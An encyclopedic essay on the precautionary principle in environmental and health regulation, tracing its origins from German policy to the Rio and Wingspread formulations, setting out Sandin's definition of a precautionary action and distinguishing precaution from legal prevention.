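# Precaution, prevention and pessimism as grounds for regulating risky technologies

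## Background: the precautionary principle and the kinds of doubt it addresses

The precautionary principle is any of several rules in law and public policy that allow or require governments to act against a serious threat before scientists have proved that it exists. It began in environmental policy in the 1970s and has since spread to food safety and public health. It is usually summarized as "better safe than sorry", but writers disagree so widely about how to turn that slogan into a rule that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* uses the plural. Governments can also restrict a technology on other grounds, including prevention and pessimism, and in practice people confuse the three.

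In the 1980s the European Community banned growth hormones in beef production. In the trade dispute that followed, the United States argued that the ban had no scientific basis because hormone-treated beef posed no risk to human health. In *The Precautionary Principle and the Concept of Precaution*, the philosopher Per Sandin (2004) reads this complaint as a denial that Europe had good reasons to believe that harm might occur at all.

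Suppose a European official had defended the ban by saying "we must act". She might have meant that hormone residues could harm people who eat the meat, and that this possibility was reason enough to keep them out even though nobody yet knew whether they did. That is an argument from precaution. She might have meant that toxicologists had already shown how the hormones cause a disease. That is an argument from prevention, which in law means acting against a harm whose cause is already established. Or she might have expected things to go badly whenever farmers and drug companies alter food. That is pessimism, and it reflects her general beliefs more than evidence about hormones. The American objection would refute the argument from prevention. It would defeat the argument from precaution only if there were no good reason even to suspect harm. It would not affect the pessimistic argument, which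 never relied on hormone studies.

Measures can also be wrongly called precautionary. Tributyltin (TBT) is a compound that paint makers added to ship paint to keep marine life off hulls. Sandin quotes Santillo, Johnston and Langston, who did not think the restrictions on TBT were useless but refused to call them precautionary. Their reason was that governments acted only after extensive documentation of ecological damage.

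### From German policy to Rio and Wingspread

Most commentators place the origin of the principle in West Germany in the mid-1970s, according to *The Precautionary Principle in the International Arena*. The German term is *Vorsorgeprinzip*, and *Vorsorge* roughly means foresight or provision for the future. *Precautionary principle* (2021), a guide from Germany's federal environment agency, the Umweltbundesamt, traces the principle to the federal government's environment report of 1976. The Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *The Precautionary Principle* (1998) quotes wording from that year, which says that environmental policy is incomplete if it only wards off imminent hazards and repairs damage, and that it must also protect natural resources and make demands on them "with care". The passage is about managing resources carefully and does not mention scientific proof.

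O'Riordan and Cameron (1994), in *Interpreting the Precautionary Principle*, stress that the German idea was much broader than its English translation. It included cost-effectiveness, ethical duties towards natural systems and the fallibility of human understanding, and it gave the state a general warrant to plan and intervene. They also trace it to the "heyday of democratic socialism in the 1930s", which is hard to reconcile with the Nazi government's ban on the Social Democrats in 1933. The mid-1970s are a safer date for its origin.

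Germany then took the idea to a series of international conferences on pollution in the North Sea. At Bremen in 1984, the participants agreed that coastal states "must not wait for proof of harmful effects before taking action". The term itself appeared three years later, when the Second International Conference on the Protection of the North Sea issued its *Ministerial Declaration* (1987). Ministers from eight countries and a member of the European Commission accepted that a "precautionary approach" to the most dangerous substances might require controls before "absolutely clear scientific evidence" had established a causal link. They also agreed to cut emissions of substances that are persistent, toxic and liable to build up in living things, and called this rule "the principle of precautionary action". They applied it especially where there was reason to assume that damage was likely,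 even without evidence to prove the link. Their target was to cut the total quantity of such substances reaching the sea from rivers and estuaries by about half between 1985 and 1995.

The best-known version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992), adopted at the UN conference on environment and development in Rio de Janeiro that June. A ministerial declaration at Bergen in 1990 had used nearly the same sentence. The one substantive difference is that the *Rio Declaration* rules out scientific doubt as a reason for postponing "cost-effective measures", where the Bergen text had only "measures".

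The Rio Declaration does not bind states, but treaty drafters quickly took up the idea of precaution. Nicolas de Sadeleer, in *The principles of prevention and precaution in international law*, says that about 60 multilateral treaties contain it. Some call it a principle and some an approach. American policy-makers, among others, have preferred "approach" to distance themselves from the more demanding versions. De Sadeleer regards the distinction as a semantic squabble.

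The rival formulation, the Wingspread Participants' *Wingspread Statement on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), came out of a three-day meeting in Racine, Wisconsin. The Science and Environmental Health Network, which convened the meeting, reports in *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998) that the 32 participants included scientists, scholars, treaty negotiators and activists from the United States, Canada and Europe. They thought risk assessment and cost-benefit analysis gave new products the benefit of the doubt and left victims with the difficult job of proving what had hurt them.

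| | Rio, Principle 15 (1992) | Wingspread (1998) |
|---|---|---|
| Who agreed to it | Governments at a UN conference | 32 participants in a private meeting |
| Who should act | States, "according to their capabilities" | Corporations, governments, communities, scientists and other individuals |
| Threat | "Serious or irreversible damage" to the environment | "Harm to human health or the environment" |
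| State of the science | "Lack of full scientific certainty" | Some causal relationships "not fully established" |
| Consequence | This lack is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures | "Precautionary measures should be taken" |
| Burden of proof | No provision | On the proponent of the activity |
| Procedure | None in Principle 15; Principle 10 covers public participation | Open, informed and democratic, with a look at all alternatives, including no action |

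The Rio and Wingspread versions differ widely in practice. Suppose a government has good but incomplete evidence that a pesticide is killing the fish in a river, the damage would be serious, and a restriction would be cost-effective. If ministers refuse to restrict the pesticide only because the studies are unfinished, they go against Rio. If they refuse because the restriction would cost more than it is worth, they do not. The Wingspread participants asked for more. In their version, the same evidence is a reason to act, and the manufacturer has to show that the pesticide is harmless.

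This is why the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy ranks Rio as the weaker claim. But Principle 15 begins with an instruction that states apply the precautionary approach "widely", which sounds like a positive duty. How much this adds depends on whether the sentence about scientific certainty is the whole of the approach or only part of it, and the text does not settle that.

### The four-part form

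With so many versions in circulation, it helps to have a common frame for comparing them. Sandin proposed one in 1999 and restated it in his 2004 article. Many formulations of the principle, he argued, share four elements, which he called dimensions: a threat, uncertainty, action and command. Put together they make a conditional sentence:

*If there is a threat, and the threat is uncertain, then some kind of action is mandatory.*

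The core of the Wingspread statement closely fits the four-part form of threat, uncertainty, action and command. The threat is harm to human health or the environment from some activity, and the uncertainty is that scientists have not fully established some of the causes and effects. The action is "precautionary measures", and the word "should" expresses the command. The form does not cover the statement's demands about the burden of proof and open procedure.

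The form is useful for comparing versions of the principle, as the North Sea declaration of 1987 shows. The threat it addresses is far narrower than Wingspread's, covering only possible damage to one sea from the most dangerous substances. The action is also more specific, namely controlling inputs of those substances, but the command is softer, because a precautionary approach "may require" such control. The North Sea version is therefore neither clearly stricter nor clearly weaker than Wingspread overall. In Sandin's view, Rio does not fit the form at all, because it excludes an argument and does not prescribe an action.

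The action to be taken is the part of the precautionary principle that drafters most often leave nearly unspecified. "Precautionary measures" could mean a ban, a warning label, a limit on quantities or an order to do more research. The Umweltbundesamt notes that in Germany the possible responses range from measures that only gather information to outright prohibition, and that legislators have to choose among them. Two governments can therefore accept the same principle, agree on the facts and still write very different rules.

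The form also separates two disputes that are often confused. In Sandin's example, a campaigner argues that we do not know whether genetically modified crops are safe, and that we should therefore prohibit them. One opponent may reply that we do know, which disputes the facts in the first half of the sentence. Another may agree that we do not know but deny that this is a reason for prohibition, which disputes the second half. Sandin thinks that a normative debate about the principle should be about the second question, and he is surely right that no number of crop trials could answer it.

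### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

The word "uncertain" in Sandin's form covers several different states of knowledge. Decision theorists, who study how to choose rationally among options, distinguish three.

In discussions of precaution, "risk" means that the decision-maker knows all the possible outcomes and can put probabilities on them. The European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons*, part of a study of hazards between 1896 and 2000, describes conventional risk assessment as working under this condition. The agency's example is asbestos since 1965, because by then researchers knew which diseases the dust caused and had figures for how likely they were.

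Uncertainty, in the technical sense, means that the decision-maker knows the possible outcomes but has no reliable probabilities for them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. A lake seems to be dying, and nobody fully understands why. The authorities could add iron acetate to the water. Some scientists think this would save the lake, some think the lake will recover anyway, and others think it will die regardless. The treatment would also do some harm to land animals that drink there. The authorities can list the possible outcomes, but they have no sound way to say how likely each one is.

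Ignorance means that some possible outcomes have not been identified. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are the standard example. They were relatively inert under ordinary conditions and, by the usual measures, less hazardous than the substances they replaced. Until 1974, when scientists proposed a mechanism by which the ozone layer could break down, nobody had assessed the danger because nobody had thought of it. A regulator in 1960 could not have guarded specifically against an ozone hole, but the European Environment Agency argues that she could have noticed warning signs. CFCs were novel, long-lasting and certain to disperse across the world, so any problem they caused would take many years to resolve.

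These labels describe what people know at a given time, so a single hazard can pass from one to another. Observers gave clear warnings about asbestos as early as 1898, long before anyone had the figures needed to treat it as a case of risk. The agency also separates ignorance across a whole society from what it calls institutional ignorance, where somebody has the relevant information but the people making the decision do not. Better communication can cure institutional ignorance, while ignorance across a society calls for research that someone has to initiate. British scientists identified BSE, or mad cow disease, in 1986, but work to check whether cows passed it to their calves began only in 1989, and it eventually showed that they did. Throughout those years the government cited the absence of evidence as a reassurance, although hardly anyone had looked for any.

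Lawyers use "scientific uncertainty" in a sense that matches none of these exactly. De Sadeleer finds no definitive definition of the term but lists the ways uncertainty arises: the science may be too undeveloped to explain cause and effect, there may be too many variables to disentangle, or the data may be missing, out of date or contradictory. The Umweltbundesamt refers to incomplete or uncertain knowledge of the "nature, extent, probability and causality" of damage, which covers technical uncertainty and some kinds of ignorance.

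The deeper mismatch is between legal texts, where uncertainty usually concerns how well scientists have established a causal link, and decision theory, where it concerns whether probabilities are available. For example, toxicologists may be sure that a chemical causes cancer but have no idea how often it does so at low doses. A decision theorist would call this uncertainty, though a lawyer might well treat the cause as proven.

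A government's promise to act under scientific uncertainty means little unless it specifies how much evidence is needed, so treaties and statutes tend to set a standard of evidence. Under the North-East Atlantic marine convention, as the OSPAR Commission's *Precautionary Principle* explains, states take measures when there are "reasonable grounds for concern", even without conclusive evidence of a causal relationship. The European Environment Agency ranks this standard above "scientific suspicion of risk" but below "balance of evidence" and the criminal law standard of "beyond all reasonable doubt".

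Each ground requires different evidence and supports a different rule. To defend the beef ban as precaution, the European official needs credible reasons to think that residues might harm people and that a ban would help. She does not need proof of the causal link, but a rule based on incomplete knowledge is easiest to defend if she is willing to revise it when the knowledge improves. To defend the ban as prevention, she does need the link, and with it she can justify a rule aimed at the cause, as regulators do when they try to eliminate exposure to asbestos dust. If the Americans show that nobody has established the cause, the argument from prevention fails, but the argument from precaution can survive. If her real ground is pessimism, she needs forecasts or a record of past failures, and even a well-founded gloomy forecast is not enough for her to decide whether to ban the hormones, label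 the meat or order more tests.

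## What makes an action precautionary

The beef ban can only have been a good precaution if it was a precaution at all, and Sandin's 2004 article gives a test for that. He starts from the everyday idea of taking precautions because he thinks the legal precautionary principle is closely linked to it. Writers on the principle often explain it with proverbs such as "an ounce of prevention is worth a pound of cure", and one of them finds the principle in the oral traditions of indigenous peoples on several continents.

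He defines a precautionary action, where an action is anything that an agent does intentionally. A bush can prevent a walker from falling off a cliff, but it cannot take precautions because it does not act intentionally. Legal texts also emphasize action. According to *Third Leg of the Tripod*, a chapter of a Utrecht University thesis, action is a core element of virtually every definition of the precautionary principle.

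In Sandin's definition, an action *a* is precautionary with respect to an undesirable outcome *x* if and only if it meets three criteria:

1. Intentionality: the agent does *a* in order to prevent *x*.
2. Uncertainty: the agent does not believe that *x* is certain or highly probable if she does not do *a*.
3. Reasonableness: the agent has "externally good reasons" for believing that *x* might occur, for believing that *a* will at least contribute to preventing it, and for not believing that *x* is certain or highly probable without *a*.

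Someone who takes an umbrella on a cloudy morning meets all three conditions for taking a precaution against getting wet. The definition determines only whether an action is a precaution, not whether anyone ought to take it.

### Intention

A man goes to a fancy dress party with a fire extinguisher as part of his costume. A fire breaks out, and the guests put it out with the extinguisher. Bringing the extinguisher was lucky, but it was not a precaution, because he was not trying to prevent a fire.

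In Sandin's next, harder case, an employer orders a janitor to carry a fire extinguisher whenever she is on duty. The employer wants to guard against fires, but the janitor obeys only to keep her job. Sandin is inclined to say that she takes no precaution against fire, though she may be taking one against dismissal. The employer takes the precaution against fire by giving the order. Sandin finds the answer more obvious in a version where the janitor does not know what she is carrying. It is a device with a Geiger counter inside, which will play a recorded warning if radiation becomes acutely dangerous. Her boss has not told her this, to avoid worrying her. The device makes her safer, but she can hardly be taking a precaution against a danger she does not know about.

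The janitor's case matters for regulation because most people who carry out a precautionary rule are in her position. A farmer who stops giving his cattle hormones because the law forbids them may think the law is nonsense, but the ban can still be a precaution. If it is, the lawmakers took the precaution, so the test applies to their aims and reasons.

A precaution does not have to work. Suppose a woman buys a reliable fire extinguisher and maintains it perfectly, but it fails during a fire and her house burns down. She still took a precaution, because precautions are defined by what a person is trying to do and has reason to believe when she acts. The same test should apply to laws. If a government bans a food additive that later turns out to have been harmless, the ban may well have been a precaution when the government introduced it.

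### Uncertainty

People usually take precautions when they are not sure that something bad will happen. Sandin's examples include a cave-dweller who brings a stone axe in case there is a sabre-toothed tiger in the cave. The danger can even be very unlikely, as when the authorities irradiate huge quantities of mail in case some of it contains anthrax.

An action is not a precaution, though, if the harm it guards against is certain or highly probable. Wearing a parachute is a precaution for an aerobatics pilot, who hopes and believes that she will not need it, but not for a parachutist about to jump from 13,000 feet, who is almost sure to die without it.

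Whether an action is precautionary depends on the probability of the outcome it is meant to prevent, which may differ from the probability of the event that leads to that outcome. A harbour master may be nearly sure that some ship will leak oil this year, but think it unlikely that the oil will reach the beach. If she buys floating barriers to protect the beach, she is taking a precaution, but she would not be if she also expected the oil to reach it.

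"Not certain" covers what decision theorists call risk, uncertainty and ignorance, so the pilot could know the exact accident rate for her aircraft and still take a precaution. The definition is therefore broader than many accounts of the precautionary principle. *Justifying the Precautionary Principle as a political principle* (Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar, 2023) treats an extraordinary risk under conditions of uncertainty as the principle's hallmark. It assigns cases where officials can estimate the likelihood and extent of the damage to the principle of prevention. A regulator who guards against a well-measured risk of one in ten thousand would be taking a precautionary action in Sandin's sense, but on Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar's account she would not be applying the precautionary principle.

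### Good reasons

The reasonableness criterion comes from the case of a factory worker in an industrialised country who handles a hazardous chemical and is well informed about its dangers. Every morning he performs a ritual dance at the factory gates, believing it will please the evil spirits in the chemical and so protect him. He intends to prevent harm, and he need not think the harm highly probable. Sandin still denies that the dance is a precaution, because the worker has no good reason to believe it will make harm less likely.

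The worker has excellent reasons to believe that the chemical might hurt him, but no good reason to believe that dancing would help. Wearing a respirator, unlike dancing, would be a precaution against the same danger. The criterion therefore excludes both useless measures against real threats and effective measures against threats that nobody has reason to believe in from counting as precautions.

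"Externally good" means good by some standard outside the agent's own mind. For Sandin, the reasons may be good relative to the state of modern science, a particular culture or something similar, and need not be objectively good. He also requires "might occur" to mean more than logical possibility, since almost anything is logically possible.

### Naming the outcome guarded against

Sandin concludes that an action can be precautionary only with respect to some outcome, which is why *x* appears in the first line of the definition. If a motorcyclist wears a helmet to avoid head injuries and his daredevil friends despise him for it, he has taken a precaution against head injuries but not against losing his friends' respect, which he has made more likely.

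People rarely need to say what an everyday precaution guards against, since everyone knows what a helmet is for. In politics it is less obvious, so Sandin proposes as a maxim that whoever presents a course of action as precautionary should state explicitly and precisely which undesirable outcome it is meant to guard against. He thinks this would help with two common objections, that the precautionary principle forbids everything and that it replaces one risk with another. He admits that the maxim does not completely solve the problem of competing risks, but it does show how officials have framed the decision, which people in these debates often overlook.

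The word "precisely" is important. If a government says it banned hormones in beef "to protect the public", nobody can tell what evidence would bear on the ban. If it says the ban is meant to prevent cancers caused by hormone residues in meat, scientists can look for evidence that residues cause cancer, and critics can ask how much hormone people would still take in from other sources. The narrower statement also makes clear that the ban is not a precaution against other harms, such as higher meat prices or a trade war with the United States.

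The maxim is hardest to follow under ignorance. Sandin says that his uncertainty criterion covers ignorance, but an agent cannot try to prevent an outcome she has not thought of. A regulator who restricted CFCs in 1960 could at best have named a broad outcome, such as lasting worldwide damage from a gas that could not be recovered once released, and given the gas's persistence as her reason. That would satisfy the definition, but with an imprecise *x*. The less officials know about a technology, the more they will have to describe the outcome by general features such as its scale and permanence, and the harder their reasons will be to check.

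### Which criterion a dispute is about

Critics of a supposedly precautionary measure often implicitly deny that it meets one of the criteria. Sandin gives three examples, which he warns are highly simplified.

The American complaint about the beef ban was that Europe lacked good reasons for believing that the harm might occur, which is the first part of the reasonableness criterion. The Americans did not dispute that Europe's intentions were good or that a ban is a sure way to keep hormones out of meat, so defending the ban on those grounds would not have answered the complaint.

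Britain took the same position against Ireland in 2001, in a case that Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar discuss. Britain had authorised two nuclear fuel plants to release waste into the Irish Sea. Ireland asked the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea to order measures against this, arguing that even low doses of radiation could affect living things because the radioactive substances last so long. Britain replied that the precautionary principle applies only where there are "reasonable grounds for concern", and that Ireland had not made even a preliminary case that such grounds existed.

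The complaint about TBT, the ship paint additive, is the opposite one, that governments acted too late to meet the last part of the reasonableness criterion. By then, they no longer had good reasons to doubt that the damage was highly probable. The same restrictions might have been precautionary if governments had introduced them when the first worrying results came in.

Critics can also deny that a measure works. Sandin mentions this possibility without giving an example, but the Covid-19 pandemic provides one. According to Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar, about 50 countries banned flights from South Africa to try to stop the spread of the Omicron variant. Many scientists and the World Health Organization criticised the bans because there was evidence that the variant was already circulating around the world. Critics could make this objection while accepting that Omicron was a threat.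 How strong the objection is depends on what a government was trying to achieve. A government had little reason to expect a ban to keep the variant out altogether, but it may have had better reason to expect a ban to delay a surge in cases by a week or two. Sandin's maxim would bring out this kind of difference.

The dispute about biotechnology concerns intention. In 2000, Miller and Conko described the precautionary principle as an invention of people "who wish to rationalize banning or over-regulating things they don't like". They accused regulators of acting in their own interest and using "erring on the side of caution" as a convenient excuse. If they are right, regulators do not really aim to protect health or the environment, as they claim to, and their rules fail the intentionality criterion with respect to harms to either, though Sandin adds that the rules may still be precautionary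 with respect to the regulators' budgets.

Of these criticisms, Miller and Conko's is the easiest to make and the least useful. It is hard to prove. Evidence that a regulator wanted a bigger budget does not show that she was indifferent to health, because people can act with several aims at once. Even a proven bad motive would not settle whether the crops might do harm or whether the rule would help. But the suspicion is sometimes reasonable. Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar, who defend the principle, accept that some people have abused it to get rid of competitors who could not afford the procedures for showing that their products were harmless.

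According to Sandin, a measure that fails the test is not necessarily bad, but the failure is a reason to discuss whether the measure is legitimate, or at least whether its defenders have justified it in the right way. Only the justification was in question with TBT, whereas the legitimacy of the beef ban itself was in question if the Americans were right about hormones.

### Where "highly probable" begins

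Sandin gives no figure for how probable an outcome must be before acting against it no longer counts as precaution, and his wording shifts between "highly probable" and "very probable". The parachute cases are clear because they lie near the two ends of the probability scale. It is less clear whether an engineer who thinks a dam has a 60 per cent chance of failing in the next flood is taking a precaution by reinforcing it.

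The vagueness may not be serious. In *Five charges against the precautionary principle* (2002), Sandin, Peterson and colleagues argue that the principle is no vaguer than other decision principles and that elaboration and practice can make it precise, as they do for the others. The same defence would work for "highly probable". A food safety agency could set a threshold for its own purposes, even if ordinary speakers never agree on one.

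A more awkward problem is that prevention in the legal sense requires an established cause, and a high probability of harm does not establish one. Imagine that fish have died in nine of the ten rivers where farmers used a new pesticide, but nobody has yet ruled out other explanations. Officials may reasonably think it highly probable that fish will die in the next river too. If they ban the pesticide, the ban is not precautionary in Sandin's sense, because the harm is too probable, or preventive in the legal sense, because the cause is not established. The officials clearly still have grounds for acting, so Sandin's upper limit is best read as a description of how people use the word "precaution" and should not serve as a legal cut-off.

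The definition also refers to high probability twice, once for what the agent believes and once for what she has reason to believe, and the two can differ. Suppose a minister is certain that a pesticide will wipe out the country's bees, although her scientists have good evidence that this is possible but unlikely and have told her so. If she bans the pesticide, her certainty makes the ban fail the uncertainty criterion. Another minister who accepted the same evidence could issue an identical ban, and it would count as a precaution. This may be the right way to classify individuals' actions, but it is a strange way to classify laws, which it seems better to classify only by what the lawmaker has reason to believe.

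### Whether a legislature can have an intention

Sandin works out his criteria for individuals and then applies them to groups such as legislatures. He says in a note that he will not dwell on the difficulties of this step, but they are considerable for anyone applying the definition to regulation. Members of a parliament may vote for a hormone ban because they fear for consumers' health, because they want to protect local farmers from imports, or because their party told them to. A member who only follows party instructions is in much the same position as the janitor.

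One solution is to take the purpose written into the law as the legislature's intention. This is simple, but the intentionality criterion would then exclude almost nothing, because no parliament writes a self-interested purpose, such as enlarging a ministry, into a law. Another is to count the members' motives, but these are hard to discover, and a majority may not share any one of them.

It is probably better to infer a rule's aim from its design. If a ban on hormones is meant to protect consumers, it should apply to domestic beef as well as imports and cover the hormones that scientists worry about most. If it exempts domestic producers for no medical reason, people can fairly doubt the official purpose. This method also gives legislators a reason to follow Sandin's maxim, because people can compare the rule with a precisely stated outcome.

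### Who decides which reasons are good

Letting a culture set the standard for good reasons makes the case of the dancing worker harder to settle. Sandin places him in an industrialised country, where few people would accept his beliefs about spirits. In a community where everyone shared those beliefs, his reasons might be externally good, and the dance would then be a precaution. Some readers will accept that for everyday speech, but it would be a poor rule for governments, which often have to justify their measures to people from other cultures, as Europe did to the United States.

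A scientific standard is more suitable for public decisions, and the philosopher David Resnik has proposed one. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks governments should take reasonable measures against threats that are plausible and serious. A threat is plausible if there are scientific arguments for it. These can appeal to how well the hypothesis fits with other knowledge, how much it explains, whether there are precedents or analogies, and how precise and simple it is. Resnik distinguishes plausibility from probability, so a threat can be plausible even if people think it almost impossible that it will happen. His account gives some content to Sandin's requirement that *x* "might occur", but it sets a low bar, and governments that followed it would have to act against a very large number of threats.

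How strong the reasons for suspecting harm must be depends partly on what they are used for. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a distinction between normal science, which is a search for truth, and "regulatory science", which is mainly meant to reduce risk and avoid harm. A toxicologist may be right not to publish the claim that a chemical causes cancer on the strength of two small studies, even if the same studies give a regulator good enough reason to believe that it might.

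In practice, courts often decide what counts as a precaution. The OECD describes guidelines from the Dutch Ministry of Infrastructure and Water Management for applying the precautionary principle, which include additional criteria that Dutch courts use. These criteria come from research into health and safety cases. Courts can be stricter than Sandin's definition. In the Irish Sea case, most of the judges agreed with Britain that there was not enough proof of serious harm, and the tribunal's order did not mention the precautionary principle. Proof of serious harm is a much higher standard than a good reason to believe that harm might occur, so Ireland could have lost the case and still have been asking for a precaution in Sandin's sense.

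### Later accounts

Later writers have mostly moved from what "precaution" means to when governments should take precautions. The shift is understandable, because lawmakers can give a legal principle a technical meaning that differs from the everyday one, and ordinary usage does not make them wrong to do so. Analyzing that usage can still show when they are relying on the appeal of a familiar word to support something else.

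Sandin himself proposed a rule of conduct in 2009. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he treated cautiousness as a virtue, like courage or honesty, and suggested that people should do what a cautious agent would do in the circumstances. He argued that people can often tell what that is, because even uncertain threats tend to belong to familiar kinds of situation, including past failures of regulation. The encyclopedia objects that the rule is incomplete because it does not specify when people should act as the cautious agent would. The 2004 definition is more useful in a dispute like the one about beef, where each side could claim to know what a cautious person would do.

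Persson (2016) argues that extra precaution is justified when people systematically underestimate the values at stake, when the threatened effects are severe, irreversible and irreplaceable, when acting in time matters at least as much as being right, and when missing a real danger is worse than raising a false alarm. None of these conditions appears in Sandin's definition, which covers carrying an umbrella as well as banning nuclear waste. The two accounts are compatible because Sandin's identifies precautions and Persson's helps decide which of them are worth taking.

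Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar replace the test of actions with a test of arguments. They do not discuss the 2004 definition. They propose that a government may appeal to precaution against a technology or practice only if five premises hold:

1. The technology has a beneficial purpose, which it can achieve.
2. It is scientifically plausible that the technology would cause a certain harm.
3. The harm is significant.
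4. There is no morally acceptable scenario in which the potential victims would give informed consent to the risk.
5. Overall, the benefit would not compensate for the harm.

If all five hold, the government should first look for a feasible alternative that achieves the benefit without imposing such a risk. If there is none, it should require measures that reduce the harm to a satisfactory level. If no such measures exist, it should ban the technology until new evidence justifies reconsidering the ban.

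The fourth premise reflects a moral view taken from Petrenko and McArthur, who compare imposing a risk on people without their consent to playing Russian roulette with someone else's head. Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar agree that this is always wrong, but deny that morality alone can settle public policy. They point out that societies allow motor traffic, which kills people who never agreed to the risk, because making it completely safe would cost too much. They therefore regard the precautionary principle as a political principle for reconciling a community's duty not to impose such risks with its other goals. Each community should settle its own version of the five premises, preferably through public debate.

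Their account has some advantages over Sandin's as a guide to legislation. It does not depend on anyone's intentions, so it avoids the problem of the divided parliament. It also sets no upper limit on the probability of harm, so a government could use it against a harm that researchers had already documented, as they had with TBT. And it is clearer about who decides, since it leaves the causal link to scientists and the values to the public, whose preferences a government can investigate with surveys or consensus conferences.

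The argument is also narrower than Sandin's definition, which applies to any undesirable outcome, whether its source is a factory or a tiger. The argument must be directed at a practice with a beneficial purpose, so in the pandemic its target has to be the free movement of people, because a virus has no purpose. The fourth premise, about consent, is also difficult to apply where the victims are animals, as many of TBT's were. With beef, however, it covers a consideration that Sandin's criteria omit. If shops labelled the meat clearly, some customers might knowingly accept the risk from hormones. The premise would then be doubtful even if the evidence of harm were good, and the case for a ban would be weaker than the case for a label.

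## Prevention: stopping a harm whose cause is known

By the time governments restricted TBT in ship paint, the evidence against it was too strong for the restrictions to count as precautions in Sandin's sense. A lawyer would call them prevention, because scientists had established what the paint did. In ordinary speech, though, a person can prevent something without knowing about it, and economists use the word in another way. So two people who agree on every fact about a rule can still disagree about whether it is preventive.

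### Preventing something by accident

Sandin adapts his account of prevention from the philosopher John Collins, who wrote in 2000 that preventing a window from being broken means causing the nonoccurrence of a window breaking. Sandin replaces "causing" with "bringing about" to avoid philosophical disputes about causality. He says an action prevents *x* if it brings about that *x* does not happen.

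Prevention in this causal sense does not require intention. In Sandin's example, someone drinks a large glass of Fernet Branca, a bitter Italian liqueur, because he likes the taste, and the drink happens to stop a stomach infection he would otherwise have had. He has prevented the infection but has not taken a precaution against it, because he was not trying to avoid it.

Causal prevention requires success, but precaution does not. A woman whose well-maintained fire extinguisher failed took a precaution against fire damage but did not prevent any. Conversely, a government that bans foreign beef only to please its own farmers might, by luck, prevent some cancers without having taken a precaution against them.

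It is often hard to tell whether a measure prevented harm, because that depends on what would have happened without it. A man who drinks a liqueur to prevent illness and stays well might have stayed well anyway. A ministry that claims its hormone ban prevented 500 cancers has to estimate how many people would have developed cancer without the ban, which requires knowing what the hormones do. If nobody knows, the ban may well have prevented cancers, but the ministry cannot use this to defend it. Lawyers therefore need a definition of prevention that is based on evidence and that officials can apply before they act.

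### Acting against an established cause

De Sadeleer contrasts curative measures, which repair environmental damage, with preventive ones, which are meant to avert damage or to stop existing damage from spreading. The restrictions on TBT were preventive in the second sense, since they came too late for the sea life that the paint had already harmed but could limit further harm.

De Sadeleer separates prevention from precaution by how much people know about a risk. The environmental lawyer Arie Trouwborst, in *Prevention, Precaution, Logic and Law* (2009), quotes him as writing that "prevention is based on certainties". These can be certainties about a danger's cause and probability, even when the outcome is uncertain. De Sadeleer's example is Russian roulette with one bullet in a six-chamber revolver. The player cannot tell whether the next shot will kill him, but he knows how it would do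 so and that the chance is one in six, so de Sadeleer treats the danger as a matter for prevention. Precaution applies when nobody can conclusively demonstrate the probability of a suspected risk.

The passage uses two tests, whether people know the cause and whether they know the probability. The results usually agree, because nobody can properly calculate a risk without understanding what produces it. They differ when a chemical is known to cause cancer but the rate at low doses is unknown. Trouwborst suggests that the line between prevention and precaution depends on whether scientists have established and understood the causal relationship, which would make a limit on low doses preventive.

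### Where the labels conflict

Sandin and de Sadeleer set different limits on precaution. Sandin does not count an action as a precaution if the harm is certain or highly probable. De Sadeleer classes an action as prevention instead of precaution once people understand the danger well enough, even if the harm is unlikely. The table applies both tests to five cases, assuming that in each one somebody acts to avoid the harm.

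| Case | What people know | De Sadeleer's distinction | Sandin's definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wearing a parachute to jump from 13,000 feet | Without it, the jumper will almost certainly die | Prevention | Not a precaution |
| Wearing a parachute while flying aerobatics | Crashes are rare, and their rate is on record | Prevention | Precaution |
| Taking the revolver from someone about to play Russian roulette | The chance of death is one in six | Prevention | Precaution |
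| Banning a food additive after a few worrying studies | The additive might cause illness, but nobody has shown that it does | Precaution | Precaution |
| Restricting TBT after scientists documented its effects | The cause is established, and further damage is highly probable | Prevention | Not a precaution |

In the pilot and revolver cases, the harm is not highly probable but the odds are known. The labels conflict there because Sandin's uncertainty criterion also covers known odds. Neither label applies to the pesticide ban introduced after fish had died in nine of ten rivers.

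Whether an action is a precaution in Sandin's sense can also depend on how many times someone runs the risk. If the player plans to fire ten times, spinning the cylinder before each shot, his chance of dying is 1 − (5/6)^10, or about 84 per cent. Taking the revolver away before he starts is then probably no longer a precaution, although it is prevention in de Sadeleer's sense however many shots he plans.

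Regulators often face this kind of repeated risk because their rules cover many people. Suppose an additive is known to kill one in every 10,000 people who eat it, and a million people do. A shopper who avoids it takes a precaution against her own death, which was unlikely. A government that bans it can expect to save about 100 lives and be practically certain that some people would have died without the ban. With respect to deaths in the whole population, the lawyer's word "prevention" fits the ban better, because the ban is not a precaution in Sandin's sense. The example is another reason to follow Sandin's maxim about naming the outcome.

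### Whether precaution has absorbed prevention

Trouwborst agrees that prevention and precaution are different ways of reasoning, but he denies that international environmental law needs a separate principle for each.

Trouwborst thinks preventive and precautionary reasoning differ in how much uncertainty they allow. Strictly preventive reasoning justifies action only once a threat is certain, while precautionary reasoning calls for action as soon as there are warning signs. A measure can therefore become less precautionary and more preventive without being altered, as measures to protect the ozone layer did when scientists learned more about it. The boundary is also blurred because even when a risk has been carefully calculated, it remains uncertain whether the harm will occur, and the calculation may rest on a mistake about nature. Trouwborst concludes that one could call every measure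 to reduce a risk precautionary to some degree.

Trouwborst's main argument would work even if the boundary were sharp. He argues that the precautionary principle requires states to act in spite of uncertainty, not because of it. He surveys treaties, declarations and court decisions and derives from them a duty to take effective and proportional action wherever there are reasonable grounds for concern about serious or irreversible environmental harm, "including in the face of scientific uncertainty". He says that deleting the words about uncertainty would not change the duty, because they only clarify it. On his reading, the principle still applies when the harm is certain, but not when the evidence is too weak to give reasonable grounds for concern.

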